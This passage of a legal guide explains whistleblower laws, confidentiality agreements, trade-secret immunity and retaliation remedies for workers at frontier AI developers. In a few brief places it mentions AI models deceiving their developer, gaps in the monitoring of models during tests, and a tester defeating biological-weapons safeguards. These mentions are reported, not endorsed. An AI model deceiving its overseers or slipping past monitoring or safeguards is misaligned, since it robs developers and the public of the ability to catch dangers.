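SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, but this duty is narrow. The break-in at Hugging Face apparently injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the models had deceived the company in the way the law describes.

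### New York's broader test

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law fills two of the gaps in California's laws. It protects an employee who reports either a violation of law or a practice that she reasonably believes poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". She does not have to work in safety or show that more than 50 people are at risk.

The New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* defines "employee" to include former employees and individual independent contractors. A freelance tester whom a developer hires directly may therefore qualify. A tester employed by an outside evaluation firm would find it harder to claim protection for reporting the developer, because the law covers practices "of the employer" and the developer is not her employer.

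Section 740 requires an employee to make a good-faith effort to notify her employer before she reports to a public body, according to Case Western Reserve University's *NY Whistleblower Law* (2025). The law waives this requirement in some situations, such as when there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety, or when she reasonably believes that her supervisor already knows about the problem and will not fix it. The second exception would suit the biological weapons finding, because managers read the results before they released the model.

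| | SB 53 | California Labor Code 1102.5 | New York Labor Law 740 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | Employees of frontier developers who are responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Any employee | Employees, former employees and individual contractors |
| Danger that breaks no law | Yes, if it results from a catastrophic risk | No | Yes, if substantial and specific |
| Violations | SB 53 itself | Any law or regulation | Any law or regulation |
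| Government recipients | California's attorney general or a federal authority | Any government or law enforcement agency | Any public body, including federal agencies and Congress |
| Must notify the employer first | No | No | Usually |

### The laws that take effect in 2027

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will impose duties on frontier developers much like those in SB 53, but it has no whistleblower section. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original version protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state attorney general. Cooley says the amendments signed in March 2026 removed these protections, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says an earlier amendment did.

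Alex Bores, the assembly member who sponsored the act, told MultiState that his office believed New York's labour law already covered most, if not all, of the same conduct. He is largely right, because section 740 covers both dangers and violations of law, which from January will include breaches of the act. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives individuals no right to sue over a breach, but it leaves their existing rights alone, so a worker fired for reporting one could still sue under section 740. New York workers still lose something, because the act does not require developers to set up an anonymous internal channel like California's.

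Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. A worker there should have a lawyer check whether it protects whistleblowers, but she may be protected even if it doesn't. Since 2025, the Illinois Whistleblower Act has protected employees who tell a government agency, in good faith, about a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

### New York asks AI workers to come forward

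In September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James urged workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal, which accepts anonymous reports. According to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), the alert was addressed to anyone with relevant inside knowledge and named no company or investigation. State officials said the office can act on some violations of federal law, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In November, James announced a dedicated unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

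The alert created no new protection from retaliation. A New York worker who uses the portal relies on section 740, whose rule on notifying the employer makes it hard to stay anonymous. If she warns her manager on Monday and the state contacts the company on Friday, the manager will probably guess who sent the report.

A Californian covered by SB 53 could lose that law's protection by reporting a danger only to the New York attorney general's portal. New York's attorney general is not a federal authority, and SB 53's reference to "the Attorney General" almost certainly means California's. The employee can avoid this risk by also sending the report to CAISI or the FBI.

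### The biological weapons finding in three jobs

Suppose three employees of frontier developers each learn of a biological weapons finding like the one in the test case, report it to CAISI, and lose their jobs.

The first is a risk assessor in San Francisco who helped run the volunteer trial. She is a covered employee, CAISI is a federal authority, and a dangerous virus could easily kill more than 50 people. The company's best argument is that the model only repeated public information. She can reply that the volunteers who used the model did far better than those who had only a search engine. That helps, but the exclusion depends on whether the information is public, not on whether a novice could find and use it. Her case would be much stronger if she had examples of advice that the testers could not find anywhere else.

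The second employee works in the same office on the customer app, and read the results on an internal message board. She probably isn't a covered employee, so section 1102.5 protects her only if she has a violation to report. If her employer is a large frontier developer, she should compare what happened with the company's published framework and the report that accompanies each new model. The company may have promised in the framework not to release a model whose safeguards fail this kind of test. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, so leaving out the trial could be a violation even if the company said nothing false. But if the framework lets managers use their judgement and the report describes the trial accurately, she has no violation to report, and the risk assessor should contact CAISI instead.

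The third is an engineer in Austin. Texas's whistleblower act covers public employees, and the main exception Texas courts have made for private workers protects those fired for refusing to commit a crime. Working for a company based in California may not help her, because the Institute for Law & AI reads California's Labor Code as covering only employees whose contracts are governed by California law. If her employer is a federal contractor, she can seek protection under the contractor statutes. Otherwise, her employer can probably fire her lawfully for sending CAISI the same results the risk assessor sent.

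## Taking evidence to an agency: confidentiality agreements, trade secrets and controlled information

A worker covered by a whistleblower statute can still lose her case because of how she made her report. If she copies thousands of files, or sends even a relevant file to the wrong person, the company has a lawful reason to dismiss her and perhaps grounds to sue. Before she sends anything, she has to decide whether to tell the company first, whether to give her name, whether to hire a lawyer, and whether to hand over documents or only describe them.

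### Telling the company first

An internal report is often the quickest way to get a danger fixed, and no secrets leave the company. Sarbanes-Oxley, the False Claims Act, the contractor statutes and SB 53 all protect internal reports to the right person, and New York's section 740 usually requires an internal report. An email to a manager also helps an employee prove later that the company knew about her concern.

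Going straight to an agency makes more sense if managers might destroy evidence, or if they already know about the problem and have decided to accept it. Some laws also protect a worker only after she has reported to the government. Dodd-Frank requires her to report to the SEC before the retaliation, and section 1513(e) covers only information given to a law enforcement officer.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from twenty House Democrats, which says that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face incident that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. That answer would be useful to an employee who later went to an agency, because it shows that managers knew of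 the risk.

Developers' own policies promise more than they did a few years ago. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study from the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), reports that OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. The policy forbids retaliation and says employees may report to government agencies. OpenAI also has a hotline for anonymous reports. AIWI warns that the ban on retaliation may not be legally binding, and that the policy does not clearly make the handling of reports independent of the company's lawyers, human resources staff and executives.

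As of January 2026, no other major AI company had published its full policy, though Anthropic had committed to do so. That month the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, scored companies on whether they say confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot stop safety reports. Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta and xAI scored 0. It helps an employee to read her company's policy before she reports, because ignoring its procedures gives managers something to complain about. However, a court might not enforce the policy.

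### Anonymity and lawyers

The FTC and the SEC both accept anonymous reports. A worker who wants an SEC award can report anonymously only through a lawyer, and the SEC must learn who she is before it pays her. OSHA does not accept anonymous retaliation complaints, because it has to investigate what happened to a particular employee.

A worker who leaves her name out of a report may still be identified. If only six people opened the test results she describes, the company can use its access records to find her. Specialists told GAO that many employers can monitor staff communications and may find evidence of a report there. Personal devices may not be safe either. OpenAI reportedly checked the personal phones of three researchers before it dismissed them in 2026, and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with an outside researcher. Once a worker expects a legal dispute,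 deleting messages about it can also damage her case.

Anonymity also makes retaliation harder to prove. A worker can often limit this problem by giving the agency her name, asking it to keep the name confidential, and saving dated proof of her report. If the company later learns that she made the report and punishes her, she can show that the report came first.

A worker can usually tell her own lawyer things she cannot safely tell anyone else, and the lawyer can ask an agency how to deliver sensitive evidence without identifying her or the company. The company's in-house lawyers can't fill this role because they represent the company. Most statutes don't require a whistleblower to have a lawyer, and some specialists told GAO that legal fees deter people from reporting, but AIWI helps AI workers find lawyers who charge nothing.

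### What a confidentiality agreement can forbid

A confidentiality agreement can lawfully forbid an employee to give model weights to a rival, publish test results or brief a journalist on an unreleased product, but courts generally will not enforce one to stop her from reporting a crime to the authorities. In a 2023 memo that GAO quotes, FTC staff similarly wrote that contract terms that impede investigations are "contrary to public policy and therefore unenforceable".

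Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code forbids employers from adopting any policy that prevents employees from reporting violations of law to the government. Since 2015, federal spending laws have barred agencies from contracting with companies whose confidentiality agreements restrict lawful reports of waste, fraud or abuse to federal investigators.

The law is less clear when a worker reports a danger that breaks no rule. If no statute protects the report, a court would have to weigh the public's interest in hearing about the danger against the company's interest in secrecy. Bullock and Arnold think there is some chance that a company would lose such a case under state law, but they add that the threat of a lawsuit could silence a worker who would have won.

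GAO's March 2026 study found the same problem in other industries. Most of the specialists it interviewed said that unclear or overly restrictive agreements discourage reports, even when no court would enforce them, because employees may not know they are unenforceable. Thomas Le Bonniec, who worked for an Apple subcontractor, had a contract that threatened "monetary damages" for sharing confidential information outside work and made no exceptions. He struggled at first to come forward with allegations about the privacy of Apple's voice assistant, Siri, according to Fortune (2023).

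FTC officials told GAO that some people had refused to help investigations, or had limited their help, because of confidentiality agreements. Others would talk only after notifying the company under investigation, as their contracts required, which gave the company time to prepare its answers. GAO's study relied on interviews with four agencies and six organisations, so it is good evidence that the problem exists, but it does not measure how many reports never reach the government.

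### The OpenAI exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024. The company asked departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them ever to criticise it or to reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign or broke the agreement risked losing their vested equity, the share of the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, though he estimated that the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued it at $1.7 million to $2 million.

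Because he refused to sign the exit agreement, he could criticise the company in public and talk about the agreement itself, which those who had signed could not do. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, so he was not free to disclose everything he knew.

The news site Vox published an investigation on 17 May. Six days later, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms, unless those terms bound both sides, and said it would remove the language from future exit paperwork, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Kokotajlo kept his equity, according to *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*.

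On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks are not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop using agreements that prohibit criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support open criticism as long as it protects trade secrets. Their most ambitious request was that companies not punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

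### Rule 21F-17 and the complaint to the SEC

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from communicating directly with the agency about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can act on the wording of an agreement alone. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a form that required witnesses in internal investigations to get permission before discussing the investigation, although the SEC knew of nobody the form had stopped from contacting it.

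The largest penalty is $18 million, which J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay in January 2024. The firm had asked customers who received settlements or credits to sign agreements that let them answer the SEC's questions but not contact it on their own initiative. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023, the SEC fined Monolith Resources, an energy company, $225,000 because its exit agreements required employees to give up whistleblower awards, even though the agreements allowed them to report.

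In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the company's agreements. They alleged that the non-disparagement terms made no exception for reports to the SEC, that staff needed the company's consent to give confidential information to federal authorities, and that staff had to waive whistleblower awards. Whistleblower Network News reports that their lawyers cited Rule 21F-17 and the federal trade-secret law, among others. On these allegations, the complaint closely resembled cases the SEC had already won or settled. OpenAI's decision to change its exit paperwork would not have been a complete defence, because the SEC acted against KBR even though KBR also agreed to correct its form.

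No enforcement action has become public. Senator Grassley, who later introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, wrote to OpenAI to ask how many SEC investigations it had faced and how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities (Grassley, 2024). An employee who has to request permission tells the company about her report before the government receives it.

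The rule protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. A company does not break it by threatening an engineer for calling CAISI about a dangerous model, unless she is also telling the SEC about something like a misleading statement to investors. Of the four agencies GAO studied, only the SEC takes direct action against restrictive agreements. By November 2024 it had brought 32 cases over attempts to impede reports, eleven of them in the previous fiscal year. OSHA refuses to approve settlements that restrict future reports to the government, but otherwise acts against an agreement only if an employer uses it to retaliate. The FTC can publish warnings and, in rare cases, ask the Justice Department to consider an obstruction charge. The Bureau of Industry and Security, CISA and CAISI also have no equivalent rule.

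### Immunity for disclosing a trade secret

Test results, security plans and model weights can all be trade secrets. In 2016, Congress gave whistleblowers immunity from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade-secret law (18 U.S.C. 1833(b)). The immunity applies when a person discloses a secret "in confidence" to a government official or a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". It also applies when she includes the secret in a court filing made under seal.

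| Recipient of a confidential report about a suspected violation | Does the immunity apply? |
|---|---|
| An official at the FBI, the SEC or CAISI | Yes |
| A state attorney general or local police officer | Yes |
| A member of Congress | Probably, as a federal official |
| The worker's own lawyer | Yes |
| A journalist | No |
| A researcher at an outside safety organisation | No |

The list of officials is much broader than in most retaliation laws. It includes staff at CAISI, even though CAISI is not a regulator, and local police, who usually do not count under section 1513(e).

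The suspected violation can be of state law. Suppose the engineer in Austin from the previous section learns that her company, a large frontier developer, skipped a test it had promised in its published framework. She may have no protection from dismissal, but because she suspects a violation of California's SB 53, she can disclose the secret test plan to CAISI without liability under trade-secret law. If she reports only a danger that involves no suspected violation, this immunity does not apply.

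Four other limits matter:

- **Dismissal.** The section does not forbid an employer to fire anyone, so a worker still needs a retaliation statute.
- **Contracts.** It refers only to trade-secret law, and a company might still sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement. The worker would then have to argue that enforcing the agreement is against public policy.
- **Access.** It does not excuse breaking into a system or using a colleague's password to get the evidence.
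- **Purpose.** The word "solely" lets a company argue that someone who also took the files to a new employer had another motive.

Workers may also have to prove that they meet the conditions. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had removed documents and given them to his lawyer. He claimed the immunity, but the federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case at the outset because the record did not yet show what the documents contained or whether he would use all of them to report a violation.

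Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements with employees and contractors, or refer to a company policy that explains it. If they do not, they cannot recover extra damages or legal fees under the federal trade-secret law from a worker who did not receive the notice.

### How much to copy

Most statutes protect a report that only describes the evidence, and a description is often enough to start an investigation. A worker can give an agency the title, date and location of a document, and an agency with subpoena power can demand the original. CAISI has no subpoena power, which is another reason to send a report to the FBI or SEC as well. However, documents are more persuasive than descriptions, and a company might delete the only proof before investigators arrive.

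Courts are much more sympathetic to a worker who takes a few relevant pages than to one who copies everything. Mary Cafasso, an employee of the defence contractor General Dynamics C4 Systems, copied almost 11 gigabytes of data before bringing a False Claims Act case. The files included other companies' trade secrets, messages with lawyers and a patent application under a government secrecy order. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that she had broken her confidentiality agreement. The court left open whether public policy could ever excuse this kind of copying, but said a worker would at least have to show why taking the documents was reasonably necessary.

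Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at a California bank, copied records that he believed showed wrongdoing and gave some to federal regulators. The bank sued him. In *Erhart v. BofI* (2017), a federal judge refused to reject his public-policy defence before trial. In 2022, a jury awarded him $1.5 million in his own case against the bank.

In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), a discrimination case, the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, listed six factors for judging an employee's disclosure of confidential documents: how she got them, whom she gave them to, what they contained, why she disclosed them, what the employer's privacy policy said, and whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy. Kathy Niswander lost after giving her lawyers confidential customer files that had nothing to do with her claim of unequal pay.

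Copying too many documents can reduce a worker's compensation even if she proves retaliation. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), a secretary at a newspaper had copied confidential financial papers in case she needed them, and the newspaper learned of this only after dismissing her. The Supreme Court let her age discrimination claim continue, but held that if the newspaper would have fired her for the copying alone, she should generally not get her job back, and her back pay should normally stop on the date it learned of the copying.

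The engineer with the biological weapons finding should therefore take only documents that she can already open as part of her job. The results summary and the email in which managers approved the release might be enough. She does not need the model weights, the whole evaluation folder or her colleagues' private messages. If she fears that the company will delete the rest, she can list the files and ask the agency to demand that the company preserve them.

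### Export-controlled data and dangerous findings

A worker who reports a chip-smuggling scheme could break export law if she attaches controlled chip designs to her report. Emailing the designs to a journalist in London or carrying them abroad on a laptop is an export. Showing them to a lawyer's assistant who is in the United States on a work visa can also be an export under the deemed-export rule. The State Department has similar rules for technical data about military systems. The trade-secret immunity does not excuse violating either set of rules.

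Giving the designs to an American official inside the United States is not an export. A worker should still begin with a description and ask the agency how to send the rest, because an ordinary email account may store copies abroad. The serial numbers and shipping papers will usually be more useful to investigators than the designs.

Government contractors may also hold "controlled unclassified information", the official label for unclassified material that laws or policies require agencies to protect. Under federal regulations, this label does not change whistleblowers' legal protections. A contractor's engineer can therefore give labeled test results to an inspector general under section 4712, but if she sends them to her personal email account first, she may break security rules that the company can enforce.

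Some unmarked findings still need careful handling. Transcripts in which a model explains how to produce a virus could help a reader make one. The engineer can report that eleven of twenty volunteers produced workable plans, and that a tester defeated the safeguards in an afternoon, without attaching the plans or the method. Instructions for nuclear weapons pose a greater risk to the person reporting them, because under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 information about weapon design can be classified as soon as it exists. Anyone who finds such information in a model's output should use the channels for classified reports.

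### Newspapers and outside researchers

Most private-sector whistleblower statutes do not protect reports to journalists. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), Boeing had fired two auditors who told a Seattle newspaper about what they saw as weak controls on the company's financial data. The auditors argued that a newspaper story might alert the government to the problem, but the Ninth Circuit held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports to the recipients it lists, not leaks to the media. The First Amendment does not protect employees from retaliation by a private employer, because it restrains only the government.

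Outside safety researchers are in the same position as journalists, even if they understand the danger better than any agency. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Chan (2026) reports that the company described a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Balesni said he thought OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests.

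Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation, and he said talking to METR was his job. That role makes his case look much less like leaking secrets to a stranger, but it probably does not bring him under a whistleblower law, because METR is neither a government agency nor part of OpenAI.

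*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock as saying that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to external AI safety organisations and that there probably shouldn't be one. He reserved judgement on whether the dismissals were right. A company has a legitimate interest in deciding which outsiders see its secrets, and a nonprofit may not be able to protect those secrets from theft. But the "Right to Warn" signatories reasonably argued that official channels are of limited use when no regulator has power over the danger.

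If the researchers' account is accurate, they broke no promise of secrecy, but an at-will employer can still fire someone for talking to outsiders. A safety researcher covered by SB 53 could also send CAISI the evidence of a catastrophic risk that she wants to show METR. She would then have a claim if the company fired her for reporting to CAISI, but the company could still say that it fired her for talking to METR.

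## Responding to retaliation: deadlines, proof and remedies

To get a remedy for retaliation, a worker must file a claim under a particular statute before its deadline, which can be as short as 30 days. In an illustrative case, an engineer at a publicly traded AI developer emails her director on 10 March to say that the company has told investors about a safety test it never ran. On 14 April he gives her her first poor review in four years. On 15 June the company dismisses her, citing two missed deadlines.

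### How long a worker has to file

| Statute | Deadline | First step | Jury | Causation test | Remedies besides reinstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace hazards, section 11(c) | 30 days | OSHA | Worker cannot sue | But-for | Back pay, compensatory and punitive damages |
| Aviation safety, 49 U.S.C. 42121 | 90 days | OSHA | No | Contributing factor | Back pay, compensatory damages |
| Money laundering and sanctions, 31 U.S.C. 5323 | 90 days | OSHA | Yes, after 180 days | Contributing factor | Double back pay, compensatory damages |
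| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | 180 days | OSHA | Yes, after 180 days | Contributing factor | Back pay, special damages |
| Vehicle safety, 49 U.S.C. 30171 | 180 days | OSHA | Yes, after 210 days | Contributing factor | Back pay, compensatory damages |
| New York Labor Law 740 | 2 years | State court | Yes | Usually but-for | Lost pay; punitive damages if wilful |
| Federal contractors, 41 U.S.C. 4712 and 10 U.S.C. 4701 | 3 years | Inspector general | Yes, after a denial or 210 days | Contributing factor | Back pay, compensatory damages |
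| False Claims Act, section 3730(h) | 3 years | Federal court | Usually | Usually but-for | Double back pay, special damages |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Generally 3 years | State court | Yes | Contributing factor | Back pay, other damages |
| Dodd-Frank, section 21F | 6 years, or 3 from learning the facts | Federal court | Statute does not say | "Because of" the report | Double back pay |
| Whistleblower Protection Act | None fixed | Office of Special Counsel | No | Contributing factor | Back pay, compensatory damages |

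The time limit for filing a complaint runs from the retaliation, not from the original report. For the statutes OSHA enforces, it starts when the employer acts and tells the worker, according to OSHA's *How to File a Whistleblower Complaint*. The engineer therefore has until 11 October to file a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint about the review and until 12 December to file one about the dismissal. If the company told her on 1 June that her job would end on 15 June, the deadline for the dismissal complaint is 28 November instead.

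OSHA extends these deadlines only in limited circumstances, so she should not wait for the result of an internal appeal before filing. If she misses the October deadline, she loses her separate claim over the review, but she can still use the review as evidence that the dismissal was retaliation.

A worker who may be covered by several statutes should file by the earliest deadline. For example, an employee of a listed company who reports illegal chip sales to Iran might have both a sanctions claim and a Sarbanes-Oxley claim. If she files 100 days after the retaliation, only the Sarbanes-Oxley claim is in time.

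Some of the longer deadlines are shorter in practice than they appear. Dodd-Frank's text in the U.S. Code bars a lawsuit filed more than six years after the violation or more than three years after the worker knew or should have known the important facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. A dismissed worker usually knows those facts at once, so she should treat three years as her limit. The defence contractor statute, *Contractor employees* in the U.S. Code, gives a worker who has complained to the inspector general two years to sue once she has the right to. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *3.905-1 Remedies* gives civilian contractors' employees the same two years.

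Federal employees have no fixed deadline for complaining to the Special Counsel, but the Special Counsel may decline a claim if the employee has known about the retaliation for more than three years. If the Special Counsel closes the case, the employee has about two months to take it to the Merit Systems Protection Board. A worker who loses a security clearance has to use a separate appeal with its own deadline.

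### A case at the Labor Department

The engineer can file her complaint with OSHA online, by phone, by letter or in person. If OSHA investigates, it will tell the company about the complaint, so it advises workers to leave witnesses' names off the form.

OSHA first checks whether a complaint meets the statute's basic requirements. Most go no further. In fiscal year 2025, OSHA docketed 3,352 of the 14,125 complaints it received, or about a quarter. Many of the rest concerned matters outside its jurisdiction.

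If the case proceeds, an investigator asks the company for its explanation and lets the engineer respond. *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, by Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that advises employers, adds that the investigator may then interview managers and colleagues, review documents or try to arrange a settlement. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, OSHA is supposed to finish within 60 days. If it has not, the engineer can ask it to decide on the evidence it already has, but this is risky if the investigator has not yet seen her best evidence.

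If OSHA finds reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated, it can order the company to reinstate the employee immediately. Objecting does not suspend this preliminary order, but the company might still refuse to obey. In *Bechtel v. Competitive Technologies* (2006), the Second Circuit overturned a judge's order enforcing a preliminary reinstatement under Sarbanes-Oxley. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons, and one thought that courts had no power to enforce such orders.

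Either side has 30 days to object to OSHA's findings and ask for a hearing before a Labor Department administrative law judge. The judge considers the evidence afresh, without a jury. PEER's *Whistleblower Provisions in More Than 20 Laws*, a guide from a nonprofit that represents whistleblowers, warns that these judges generally award modest damages, lower than juries do. The losing side can appeal to the department's Administrative Review Board and then to a federal appeals court.

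If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, and the engineer has not delayed it in bad faith, she can start the case again in federal court and ask for a jury. OSHA's rules require her to notify the department within seven days of suing.

A whistleblower may be able to go to court even if OSHA has rejected her complaint. Suppose she files on 1 July and OSHA dismisses the complaint in October. If she objects within 30 days, the Department of Labor will probably still be considering her case on 28 December, when the 180 days end, and she can then go to court. If she does not object, OSHA's decision becomes final and she loses the right to a hearing and a jury trial. A lawsuit gives her stronger powers to demand the company's documents, but it usually costs more than a hearing.

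A worker who reports a workplace hazard cannot herself sue for retaliation under section 11(c). If OSHA finds in her favour, the Labor Department's lawyers decide whether to sue. If OSHA dismisses her complaint, she can ask it to review the decision.

The first step may also change. The administration's fiscal 2027 budget proposal would leave OSHA with section 11(c) and move the other 24 statutes, including Sarbanes-Oxley, to a new Office of Civil Rights in the Labor Department. OSHA says these cases have slowed its work on workplace safety. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns* (2026) quotes Richard Miller, a former Democratic congressional aide, predicting that the transferred cases "are going to rot".

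His prediction may be too pessimistic. The plan would transfer a third of OSHA's whistleblower staff (38 of 114) and about 30% of the complaints. But the new office would have other duties, and OSHA's whistleblower staff had already fallen from 145 in 2023. Labor lawyers told Bloomberg Law that the department could transfer the work without legislation, so workers may need to check where to file.

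### Proving that the report led to the dismissal

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the engineer has to show that she made a protected report, that the company knew about it, that the company punished her, and that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment. Her email to the director is strong evidence of the first two. The dismissal is clearly a punishment. The review may be one too, especially if it reduced her bonus, because losing a bonus could discourage a reasonable worker from reporting.

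The timing and her four years of good reviews help to show that her report contributed to the action against her. Any sign that the director began recording her missed deadlines only after he received the email would also help. Under *Murray v. UBS*, she does not have to prove that he wanted revenge.

The company might say that a vice president dismissed her without knowing about the email. She can still win if the vice president relied on a review that the director wrote to punish her. The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a case about discrimination against an Army reservist.

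If she proves these points, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her even if she had never sent the email. Showing that two missed deadlines would have justified a dismissal is not enough. In *Carr v. Social Security Administration* (1999), the Federal Circuit set out three factors for judging this defence in federal employees' cases: the strength of the employer's evidence, the officials' motive to retaliate, and the treatment of similar employees who were not whistleblowers.

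The last factor could decide the engineer's case. If five colleagues each missed two deadlines that spring and kept their jobs, the company will probably lose. It will probably win if the director had asked human resources on 2 March to dismiss her after her next missed deadline, and the company had recently dismissed two other engineers for missing deadlines. Even if the email then made the director more eager to dismiss her, the company could show that it would have done so anyway.

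The choice of statute matters most when the evidence is mixed. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 65% chance that the company would have dismissed an employee even if she hadn't made the report. Courts don't use exact percentages, but this would normally fall short of the clear and convincing evidence that the company needs under Sarbanes-Oxley, so she wins. Under a but-for test she loses, because she has to show that the company would probably have kept her if she hadn't made the report.

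If she had also written to the SEC before the dismissal, she could claim double back pay under Dodd-Frank. But that statute forbids retaliation "because of" a report, which courts usually read as requiring but-for causation. She should therefore bring both claims if she can.

State law may help her too. Gitau and colleagues point to California's SB 497, which creates a presumption of retaliation when an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of a protected report. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of another reason. The presumption covers the engineer's poor review, which came 35 days after her report, but not her dismissal, which came after 97 days.

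### What happens to complaints

The table uses OSHA's outcome figures for fiscal year 2023, the latest year for which OSHA has published a breakdown. For Sarbanes-Oxley, the table combines six years because a single year has only about a hundred cases.

| Outcome | All statutes, 2023 | Sarbanes-Oxley, 2018 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA found for the worker | 23 (0.6%) | 9 (1.1%) |
| Settled | 868 (23.8%) | 156 (19.4%) |
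| Dismissed | 2,154 (59.0%) | 466 (58.0%) |
| Moved to federal court | 42 (1.2%) | 89 (11.1%) |
| Withdrawn | 562 (15.4%) | 83 (10.3%) |
| Total | 3,649 | 803 |

OSHA almost never rules for a worker, but many cases settle. About a fifth of the Sarbanes-Oxley cases ended in a settlement or a finding for the worker. The money-laundering statute has a much shorter record. OSHA completed 21 cases under it from 2021 to 2023, of which workers settled three, withdrew seven and lost eleven.

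These figures do not measure how often employers retaliate or how often workers with good claims succeed. A settlement might be worth anywhere from two weeks' pay to two years' pay, and a company may pay a small sum to end a weak case. A worker who withdraws may have given up or reached a private agreement. Workers who move to federal court may have better evidence or better lawyers than average, and OSHA's table does not include the outcomes of their cases there.

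The figures also leave out many workers. Companies may settle the strongest claims before anyone files, and frightened workers may never complain. Claims under Dodd-Frank, the False Claims Act and the contractor statutes do not go through OSHA. Nearly three-quarters of the cases in the 2023 column were about workplace safety, and OSHA does not count AI cases separately.

OSHA has recently become faster. In fiscal year 2025 it completed 3,245 investigations, and the average age of its pending cases fell to 151 days, from 187 the year before. That average measures how long open cases have been waiting, not how long finished ones took. Law360's *Key OSHA Virus Whistleblower Insights From Watchdog Audit* reports that OSHA took an average of 279 days to close an investigation in early 2020.

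An audit by the Labor Department's inspector general (DOL OIG, 2021) found that 88% of sampled investigations in the region that includes California exceeded the legal time limit, by an average of 634 days. Hearings and appeals can add years.

### Two years of lost pay

AI companies pay many employees partly in equity, so how much a worker recovers can depend on whether a court counts equity as back pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put the median total pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. Suppose the dismissed engineer earned $557,000 a year, half of it in equity, and is out of work for two years.

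| Remedy | Without equity | With equity |
|---|---|---|
| Back pay | $557,000 | $1,114,000 |
| Double back pay | $1,114,000 | $2,228,000 |

Counting equity is worth as much as doubling her back pay. If equity made up 57% of her pay, single back pay without it would be about $479,000. These figures leave out interest, legal fees and damages for harm such as a lost reputation. They also assume she earned nothing elsewhere; courts normally subtract pay from a new job.

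Vested shares are the easier part of her claim because she already owns them. Unvested shares would have become hers only if she had stayed. The company can argue that she might have resigned before the vesting date, or that nobody knows what the shares would have been worth. She can reply that she left only because the company unlawfully dismissed her. Courts also have to choose a date for valuing the shares, which can greatly change the award if the price has doubled since the dismissal. A listed company's shares have a market price, but experts may have to value a private company's shares.

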